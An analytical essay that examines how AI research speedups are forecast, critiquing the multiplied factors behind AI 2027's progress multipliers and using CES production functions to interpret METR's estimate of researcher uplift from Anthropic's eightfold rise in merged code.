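Under Amdahl's law, the stages that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall speedup, because the stages' shares of the total time add up to 1. The five factors in Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate are ways of getting around a bottleneck. They have no time shares, so a forecaster can always add another factor without making the others smaller.

This makes the result depend on how finely the forecaster divides the list. Checking code for bugs, watching experiments as they run and using the chips more fully all count as "less waste", with a single range of 1.2 to 2. If each were listed separately with that range, the total would rise from 5.8 to about 14. The forecaster should give the three parts smaller ranges, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. In Amdahl's formula, splitting a stage into three parts also splits its share of the time, so the answer stays the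 same if each part keeps the old multiplier.

Multiplying many plausible gains can produce a very large total. Five more factors of only 1.2 each would raise 5.8 to about 14.4. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' critique of AI 2027, shows how four gains could multiply to a speedup of 2,500: AI chooses experiments 10 times better, learns 5 times more from each, prevents bugs that would have ruined half of the experiments, and needs 25 times less computing power per experiment. The critique notes that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

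Some of the individual factors do have limits. Removing waste cannot free more chip time than the company was wasting. In the example with five teams, concentrating the chips could give a gain of at most 5, even if four of the projects were worthless. A forecaster who knew how much chip time was wasted and how much the projects differed in value could replace two of the five guesses with calculations. Setting a limit on the total would still require an account of how much progress a fixed supply of chips can support when writing code takes no effort.

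Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate does not include computing power for experiments as an input, but the model that replaced it, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), does. Lifland told Filan that in the newer model, even unlimited coding would speed up research only about 15-fold if the chips and the researchers' skill at choosing experiments stayed the same.

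## When the product comes out too high: overlap, correlation and direct judgment

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for AI 2027's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, and got a progress multiplier of 417. This felt too high to them, so they forecast 25 instead, relying on two other methods that gave 26 and 24.

A superhuman AI researcher does all AI research as well as the best human, 30 times faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and listed seven more factors. Two of them are gains in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. One gain comes from quantity (presumably more copies thinking about each choice) and the other from quality.

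| Factor | Range | Midpoint | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder's multiplier | – | 5 | 5 |
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5–3 | 2.12 | 10.6 |
| Debugging experiment designs, stopping early | 1.5–3 | 2.12 | 22.5 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5–3 | 2.12 | 47.7 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 | 61 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.3–1 | 0.55 | 34 |
| Better taste through quantity | 2–8 | 4 | 134 |
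| Better taste through quality | 1.5–5 | 2.74 | 368 |

With the unrounded 5.8 for the superhuman coder, the midpoints multiply to about 430 instead of 368. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figure is 417, with a 90 percent range of 130 to 1,900.

### Counting similar gains twice

Four of the seven new factors closely resemble ones that already went into the 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland meant them as gains beyond what a superhuman coder would achieve. But some of these gains have limits, and two rounds of them approach or exceed those limits.

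Flexible prioritization now appears twice, for a combined gain of 4.5 at the midpoints and 9 at the high ends. In the earlier example with five teams, concentrating the chips could gain at most a factor of 5. The factor for less waste and the new factor for debugging and early stopping multiply to 3.3 at the midpoints. If both gains came entirely from avoiding wasted runs, about 70 percent of chip time today would have to be wasted, or 83 percent at the high ends.

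The four repeated factors multiply to about 12. Without them, the midpoints multiply to about 30, close to the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose. Some of the extra gains may be real, since a better researcher could shrink experiments that a coder could not. But the repeated factors are large enough to explain most of the gap between the full product and 25.

### From human staff to superhuman researchers in four steps

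The second method starts with an ordinary company and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips | 7 | Informal poll, adjusted |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5–6) | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25–5) | Survey of eight people |
| Most workers are copies of each other | 0.25–0.95 | Guess |
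| All four changes | 26 (8–139) | Simulation |

People who work 30 times faster do 30 hours' worth of thinking in each hour that the chips run. For them, the effect is the same as if the company had cut its computing power to a thirtieth. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore needed to know how much such a cut would slow research.

They had two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. About a quarter chose less than 20 percent faster, 37 percent chose more than twice as fast, and the rest chose the option in between. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers got six responses. The median was 1.18 times as fast with ten times the computing power and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Answers for a tenth of the computing power ranged from 0.2 to 1 and included two from one respondent, who expected theoretical research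 not to slow down but experimental work to go half as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because research at leading AI companies probably depends more on computing power than the respondents' work did. If each tenfold cut in computing power leaves 40 percent of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4 to the power of 1.48 (the base-10 logarithm of 30), which is 26 percent. They write 22 percent, apparently by mistake, and multiply by 30 to get 7. The correct figure is 7.7, which would raise the final estimate from 26 to about 29.

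The choice of 0.4 matters much more than this slip. The table keeps the other three steps the same.

| Speed with a tenth of the chips | Speed with a thirtieth | Gain from working 30 times faster | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest answer) | 9% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40% (adjusted figure) | 26% | 7.7 | 29 |
| 60% (median answer) | 47% | 14 | 52 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about this step. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AI does not sleep, so it gets more done in a day than a person working at the same speed. Kokotajlo preferred to keep the 7, partly because the poll had asked about a tenfold cut in computing power and he did not want to extrapolate too far.

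For the second step, they considered what 30 times as many workers could do when chips are scarce. The extra workers could watch experiments and stop them early, check designs for confounding factors, think harder about results, and pursue research that needs few chips. The first method lists many of the same gains separately, and its factors for debugging, fancier experiments and taste through quantity alone multiply to about 11. The second method uses a single factor of 3 for the whole group. The comparison isn't exact, because the second method has already counted the benefit of faster thinking. But guessing one number for the whole group makes it easier to allow for overlap.

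The third step is based on a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted between November 2024 and March 2025 among friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They expected an answer of 4, but the median of the eight answers was 6.25. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they counted half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

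### The direct survey and the agreement at 25

The third method uses *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the interview study that the research group Forethought published in 2025. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that their company had 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking power. They then estimated how much faster AI would progress.

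Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with a log-mean of about 5. The log-mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product, so one very large answer affects it less than an ordinary average. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 because the question was about overall AI progress, half of which they currently attribute to larger training runs. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the imagined copies were only as good as the employees they replaced. The result was 24, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 112.

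Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods gave such similar answers, and found both more reliable than the first. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, and they would agree whatever its value, so their agreement is no evidence that 2.5 is right. With a factor of 1.25 they would give 13 and 12, and with 5 they would give 52 and 48.

The methods also treat diversity differently. The interviewees' scenario matches the first two steps of the second method, which give 7 × 3 = 21. The interviews give only 10 for the same scenario, even after doubling. The second method then comes down to a similar figure by applying a discount of about one half for lost diversity. The third method does not apply this discount. But the interviewees imagined copies of every employee, so replacing those copies with copies of the best researchers should reduce diversity in both methods.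 With the discount, the third method would give about 12.

The gap between the estimates of 12 and 26 is small compared with the ranges around them, and both are far below 417. They therefore support a figure in the tens more strongly than they support 25 in particular.

The eight-person survey also affects AI 2027's multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher. The median answer to the question about research taste alone was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher as two such jumps beyond the superhuman one, so they squared 3.25, rounded to 10, and multiplied that by the superhuman researcher's 25 to get 250. If the median had been 2, the same calculation would have given 100.

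### Five researchers' factors and direct answers

The interviewers also asked how much more researchers could get from limited computing power by running experiments without bugs, designing them better, making them smaller where possible, and allocating people and chips better. Each researcher's factors can therefore be compared with their own direct estimate of the overall pace.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation | Product | Direct answer |
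|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | About the same as no bugs | – | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 | 400–20,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | Very little | – | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 | 1.4–1.5 | 3–10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the products were typically much higher than the direct answers, with a log-mean of 14 for the products and 5 for the direct answers. However, only three researchers gave numbers for all four factors, and only researcher 3's product is much too high. Researcher 1's is consistent with the direct answer, and researcher 5's is too low.

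At the midpoints of their ranges, these three researchers' products have a log-mean of about 20, compared with about 6 for their direct answers. Without researcher 3, the log-mean of the products is 1.7, which is lower than the 3.4 for the direct answers. The interviews therefore only weakly support the view that multiplying factors usually gives too high an estimate.

Researcher 3's product is so high mainly because of the estimate for better allocation, which came with a warning that the range of possibilities was very wide. The interviewees disagreed about this factor. One argued that human companies lose a lot to poor communication and to employees doing work of doubtful value, but suspected that the most important experiments go ahead anyway. Another view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments.

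The low products have a different explanation. The factors for bugs, design and smaller experiments cover only the experimental part of a project, and none of the four factors includes the time saved by doing everything else 30 times faster. Suppose experiments take half of a project's time and the rest goes 30 times faster. Researcher 5's factors then imply an overall speedup of 2.7 to 2.9, close to the low end of the direct answer. Researcher 3's factors imply 340 to 5,200, still far above 20.

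Researcher 2 mentioned four further twofold gains, from changes to architecture, data selection, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and numerical precision. These multiply to 16, almost five times the direct answer. But they may be one-time efficiency improvements, which would not keep research running 16 times faster.

The direct answers are uncertain too, and some depend on the length of the period. Researcher 4 thought three years of progress would take about a third of a year, ten times as fast, but ten years of progress would take three or four years. Researcher 5 expected the speedup to grow over a longer period. One interviewee predicted diminishing returns once companies had used up the easy improvements, while another thought a new paradigm would create more exploratory work that AI could speed up.

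The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks and thought their views were most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. If this selection makes the direct answers too high, the products are too high by more than the comparison suggests.

### Savings that overlap

Some interviewees' comments show how two factors can cover the same gain. One said that a bug, broadly defined, could include misunderstanding a question and discovering only after the experiment that it was pointless. By that definition, removing bugs and designing better experiments are partly the same improvement. Interviewees also said that teams fix most bugs in small runs before large ones. If more research moves to small runs, each remaining bug wastes less computing power.

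An example shows how much overlap can matter. A team uses 100 hours of chip time. Checking the code in advance would save 30 of them, and so would stopping hopeless runs early. Either fix alone would cut the time to 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43.

If the two fixes apply to different runs, together they save 60 hours and the speedup is 2.5. If early stopping saves 30 percent of whatever time remains after the code checks, the team needs 49 hours and the speedup is 2.0. But the hopeless runs may be hopeless because of bugs that the checks would already have caught, in which case the second fix adds nothing and the speedup stays at 1.4.

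| Number of fixes, each saving 30% alone | Separate savings | Independent savings | Same savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Impossible | 4.2 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the individual speedups gives the right total when the savings are independent, overstates it when they overlap, and understates it when they are separate. With four fixes, completely separate savings are impossible because they would add up to 120 hours. The longer the list of fixes, the more likely some savings overlap.

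A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating each gain as if the earlier ones had already happened. If early stopping would save only 10 of the 70 hours left after the code checks, its factor is 70/60, or 1.17. The product is then 1.67, which is correct because the team needs 60 hours instead of 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in part by asking what a superhuman AI researcher would add to a superhuman coder. They do not say whether they did the same among the seven new factors.

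### Errors in the same direction

Even if the gains do not overlap, general optimism could inflate every factor, as it could for the superhuman coder. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) warn in *Judgmental Decomposition* that errors in the same direction can produce a very large error in the product. A later review of the method, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also calls multiplication especially sensitive to correlated errors.

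The estimate of 417 depends on twelve guesses, five for the superhuman coder and seven more for the superhuman AI researcher. If each guess were 26 percent too high, the product would be 16 times too high, which would account for nearly all of the gap between 417 and 25.

If the superhuman coder's five factors were also each 26 percent too high, its estimate of 5.8 would fall to 1.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it only to 5, although they counted the implausible 417 as a reason for doubt. But if 417 is too high mainly because the second list repeats gains from the first, the 5.8 could still be about right. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is correct.

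### When splitting an estimate helps

MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether people estimate quantities better by splitting them into parts and multiplying. They recruited 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated its parts. MacGregor and Armstrong measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and one that is ten times too high or too low scores 10.

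| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| US auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

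Splitting helped with five of the six quantities above three million, but it made the estimates worse for three of the four quantities of about 4,000 or less. The results were especially poor for Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent. Even the median estimate of the United States population in that problem, which MacGregor and Armstrong had expected people to know, was wrong by a factor of almost 2.

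MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting a quantity into parts is worth considering when the quantity is both very uncertain and extreme (they defined "extreme" as having seven or more digits). The parts should also be easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors should not be strongly correlated.

Progress multipliers are uncertain, but none of the estimates for a superhuman AI researcher comes near seven digits. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that their seven-digit cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and depends on the unit of measurement. The other two conditions apply more clearly. Researcher 3's range for better allocation spans a factor of 10, so that part was no easier to estimate than the whole. The errors are also likely to be correlated when one person makes all the guesses.

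One of their hypotheses does support the product. They expected people with no feel for very large numbers to choose a figure that looks more reasonable but is too small. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have made a similar mistake when they rejected 417 because it felt too high. But it is unclear whether people misjudge numbers in the hundreds the way they misjudge numbers in the millions, and the repeated factors are a separate reason to doubt the product.

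Critics of forecasts that multiply probabilities often have the opposite complaint. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online review, cites several writers who argue that this method reliably makes events look too unlikely. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each give a total chance of 35 percent, which is too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Similarly, multiplying ten gains of 10 percent each gives a factor of 2.6, but the true total is lower if each gain leaves less for the next to improve.

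Psychologists have also found that how people divide a question can affect their answers. According to support theory, which describes how people judge probability, listing the separate ways something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. A forecaster who lists seven ways to speed up research may similarly arrive at a higher total than one who considers them together. But support theory is about probabilities, so it doesn't show that listing speedups has the same effect.

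In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, the closest study in subject matter, advanced programming students estimated how long they would need for specific software projects, both as a whole and by subtask. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1 percent of the students' ranges, and splitting the projects into subtasks did not make the ranges more realistic. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did help. If forecasters of AI progress are similarly overconfident, even a range as wide as 130 to 1,900 may be too narrow.

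MacGregor and Armstrong's participants were overconfident too. Those who estimated the parts expected 33 percent of their answers to fall within 10 percent of the truth, but only 9 percent did. Those who estimated directly expected 39 percent but got 11 percent.

One advantage of splitting an estimate over making a single direct guess is that measurements can correct some of its parts. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that in a practical problem, a forecaster could look up the population rather than estimate it. Similarly, a company's records could be used to correct an estimate of wasted chip time.

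Kokotajlo and Lifland have continued to combine models with direct judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), their team's account of the model that replaced AI 2027's, says that only some of the new model's inputs have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland recalls that the old model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Kokotajlo's intuition suggests an earlier date than the new model does, but he thinks it is probably wrong and mostly follows the model.

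## Letting researchers shift their time: the elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law uses the share of time each stage took before AI and assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But someone who can write code ten times faster may write much more of it or spend the saved hours on planning and analysis. Some software developers told METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that they now attempt different tasks, choosing ones that suit AI's strengths.

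In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. If the engineer produces the same eight items, they take six hours, a speedup of 1.33, which is the result Amdahl's law gives. If the engineer instead keeps spending four hours on each kind of work, the day yields four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. Measured this way, the speedup is 1.5.

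The gain in value lies between the two speedups. If a day's work is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, its value rises by a factor of 1.41. The two speedups move further apart as AI saves more time. When AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the speedup is 1.67 for the old mix of work and 3 for the new mix, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the gain in value always lies between the two speedups if people divide their time to get the most value and if doubling every output doubles the total value.

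### A formula for two kinds of work

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. In a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a single number describes how readily one input can replace another. For a researcher who divides the day between coding and everything else, it is

Y = [β n^ρ + (1 − β) o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is the value of the research.
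- n is the amount of code and o the amount of other work, each as a multiple of what the researcher produced before AI.
- β is the share of working time that coding took before AI.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. At 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. At very high values, more of one makes up for less of the other, as with two brands of coffee.

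Suppose AI makes coding g times faster and does not help with anything else, and researchers then divide their hours to get the most value. The value of their output rises by the factor

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher uplift, another name for serial labor acceleration. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) derives the same formula and its special cases. At σ = 0 the formula becomes 1/(β/g + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law. It is undefined at σ = 1, where the exponent would be 1/0, but it approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, the production function economists use most often.

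If coding took half of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the results are as follows.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Share of time spent coding afterward | Code output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 9% | 18 times |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 100 times |
| 2 | 50.5 | 99% | 198 times |

At σ = 0, researchers almost stop coding, because they need only twice as much code to match the other work they can now do. At σ = 1, they still code for half of the day. At σ = 2, they give up nearly all other work, because code can replace it and now takes so little time to produce.

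When AI speeds up both kinds of work, the overall speedup in the Cobb-Douglas case is the product of the two speedups, each raised to the power of its time share. In the example where coding became 10 times faster and the rest 2 times faster, adding up times gave 3.3 and multiplying the speedups gave 20. The Cobb-Douglas answer is 4.5, the square root of 20.

The value of σ hardly matters for small speedups. Cunningham calculates that making half of someone's work 1.1 times faster raises output by 4.8 percent at σ = 0 and by 5.0 percent at σ = 2. Making a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7 percent at σ = 0 and by 40 percent at σ = 2. Forecasts about AI research usually involve speedups at least that large, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

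A company could estimate σ by comparing how its researchers spent their time before and after they had AI. If s is coding's new share of the time, then

s/(1 − s) = β/(1 − β) × g^(σ−1)

If coding becomes 10 times faster and its share of researchers' time falls from 50 to 30 percent, σ is about 0.63 and researcher uplift is 2.5. Cunningham warns that σ may itself change when a speedup is large. People skip some tasks entirely until they become very quick to do, and then do a great many of them.

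### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa asked what this implies about researcher uplift. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion and said others at METR disagree.

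Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one. In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers spend as much time coding as before, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times faster. Researcher uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

For other values of σ, part of the change in code output comes from a change in hours. If M is the factor by which code output rose, then M is the coding speedup times the factor by which coding time changed. When researchers divide their time to get the most value, this works out to

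M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Together with the formula for U, this gives the coding speedup and the uplift for any σ. Kwa's results for M = 8 are:

| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time spent coding afterward | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes across the rows, even though researchers divide their time very differently. At σ = 0.5, they have moved most of their coding time to other work, so coding has to be 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. At σ = 2, they code for most of the day, and a speedup of 4.8 is enough to produce the same amount.

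A forecaster who knew the coding speedup instead would learn much less about uplift. If coding were eight times faster, uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output, which also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. Researchers write more code when it is quick to write and worth having, so their output is evidence of the code's value as well as the speedup.

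Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5. Lower values would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take up less than 17 percent of researchers' time, and he finds both implausible. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible, because even instant coding could only double other work, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. A commenter replied that the same facts could instead mean that code is a poor substitute for other work and researchers are writing more of it than they should.

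### Why the number 8 matters

The uplift is stable across the table partly because two opposing effects happen to offset each other. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive chart that accompanies the note, shows both. When σ is higher, more of the extra code comes from longer hours of coding, so the implied coding speedup from AI is smaller. But a given coding speedup adds more to the uplift, because code can replace other work more easily.

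Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in the natural logarithm of uplift is

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, which means that M is e squared, or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so σ has almost no effect. Solving the same equations for other amounts of code gives quite different results:

| Code output | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
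|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 times | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 times | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Kwa estimates that if code output kept growing exponentially, it passed 10 times the old level by the end of June 2026. At 10 times, the range is already 2.9 to 3.4. If the growth continues, the method will become less and less informative unless someone measures σ.

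### How much time coding took

Kwa fixed β at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He said that a more thorough analysis should vary it. With code output at eight times the old level, β matters far more than σ:

| Coding's share of time before AI | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
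| 40% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, uplift is exactly 2 if coding took a third of the time, so the claim that uplift exceeds 2 holds only if coding took more than a third.

The relevant share is coding's share of people's working hours, excluding time spent only waiting for chips. In the ten-week project, coding was 40 percent of the total time but two thirds of the human work, so eight times as much code would imply an uplift of 4. The share would be much lower for staff who spend much of the week in meetings or reading papers. Anthropic could probably estimate it better than any outsider, by asking its longer-serving researchers how they worked in 2024 or looking at their old calendars.

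### Wordier code

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. For example, AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing.

Kwa took his estimate of this effect from an early-2025 METR trial with open-source developers. Ten of them finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.22 to 2.57. The AI models of the time were also much weaker. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which would lower uplift from 2.83 to 2.1. With a further adjustment for code that matters less, Kwa gets a range of 1.84 to 2.08.

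Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by more than a factor of about 2. Lines per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. They then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Newer models do not seem much wordier than earlier ones, so he thinks most of the later rise has another cause. His argument about wordiness is reasonable, but the extra lines could still be code that nobody much needed. He also notes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

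In the discussion of the note, one commenter guessed that AI uses 25 to 66 percent more lines for the same function, or 50 to 100 percent more if extra tests and instruction files count. Someone replied that the average could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines, and proposed an experiment in which AI would delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. If a much larger share of the AI code could be deleted, the eightfold figure would need a larger correction.

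### Code that is worth little

Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered to write before AI. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistical methods for one sanity check. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick.

Cunningham gives an example from his own work. If he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would otherwise take eight hours, he seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But without AI he would not have spent those eight hours on literature reviews, so his real gain is much smaller than a doubling. Anthropic reports a more consequential case, in which its AI, Claude, made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer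 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but the company had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

Code counts therefore put an upper limit on the gain. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, in the worst case, the apparent time savings can overstate AI's value by an arbitrarily large factor.

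The CES function already allows for some of this. In the Cobb-Douglas case with M = 8, the last line a researcher writes is worth only about 35 percent of what a line was worth before AI. A further correction is needed only if the value of extra code falls faster than that. Kwa argues that this value cannot fall to zero if people spend their time sensibly. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25x on low-value code, so low-value code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 4 percent of an hour of core coding. Otherwise they would do better to write the core code by hand.

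Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single number. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of what remained after adjusting for this might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of about 1.6. He also thought Kwa gave too little weight to whose code the figure covers. Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past year, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped, even if nobody else wrote more.

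Another commenter guessed that most of the new code goes into products such as Anthropic's coding assistant. That code may be very valuable to the company without advancing research. Similarly, a developer said that AI lets their team test many more product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before. Counting merged code could also leave out some research, since Anthropic counts scripts and experimental code separately when it estimates how much of its code AI writes.

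### When AI helps least with the code that matters most

AI may speed up low-stakes code, such as code for a quick chart, far more than code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa modeled this by splitting code into two kinds that are poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.5). He assumed that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is sped up 27 times, high-stakes code is sped up 3 times.

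| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Uplift (Kwa) | Uplift with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in Kwa's model. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but his formula for the value of code conflicts with this unless they originally spent equal time on high-stakes and low-stakes code. In the first row, the formula implies that an extra hour on high-stakes code was worth nine times as much as one on low-stakes code even before AI, so sensible researchers would already have moved time to high-stakes code. Weighting each kind of code by its original share of the time removes the conflict.

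The correction reverses the trend but barely changes the range of uplift, from 2.3–2.7 to 2.4–2.8. When nearly all code is low-stakes, uplift should be close to the 2.83 for uniform code, as it is in the last column. Unequal speedups alone therefore do not bring uplift below 2. If the code is also 1.83 times wordier, the corrected model gives an uplift of 1.9 to 2.1.

### Time spent for other reasons

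All of these calculations assume that researchers use their time in whatever way produces the most research. Kwa doubts this too, because writing code with AI can be more fun than writing it by hand, and people also follow habits and company policy. One commenter added that code is an unusually visible contribution, so people may write more of it to look productive. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines of code they write.

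Even Amdahl's law can overestimate the gain when researchers spend their time badly. For the hypothetical company with 100 researchers, it gave 1.75, but the real gain was 1.5. Cunningham and Whitfill's proof rules out such overestimates only for people who use their time well.

### Help outside coding, and a lower estimate

AI help with work other than coding would increase uplift. If everything except coding also went 1.3 times faster, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. He considers such help likely. For coding agents alone, he gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, with uplift probably above 2.

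AI Futures Project starts from the coding speedup instead of code output, and its figures are lower. In its August 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo put the current coding speedup at leading AI companies at 2, based partly on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI makes research labor overall 1.7 times more productive. If coding took half of a researcher's time, a coding speedup of 2 gives a researcher uplift of only 1.4 to 1.5 for σ between 0.5 and 2.

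A speedup of 2 is hard to reconcile with eight times as much code. With that speedup, even researchers who went from coding half the day to coding all day would produce only four times as much. If Kokotajlo's figure applies to Anthropic, at least half of the company's current output must be padding or code of little value. For Kwa's estimate to hold, most of it must be useful. Asking the people who requested recently merged code to rate a sample of it would help decide between the two estimates.

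Kwa's central estimate also assumes that coding took about half of researchers' time. If it took a third, and only half of the new code is equivalent to the old, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.6. An uplift above 2 is plausible, but the count of merged lines does not establish it.

### Hours cannot become chips

In the CES function, researchers who save time on coding can spend it on any other work. This describes people better than fixed time shares do, but it covers only what people do. A researcher with a free afternoon can read results more carefully or plan a better experiment, but cannot make a training run finish sooner.

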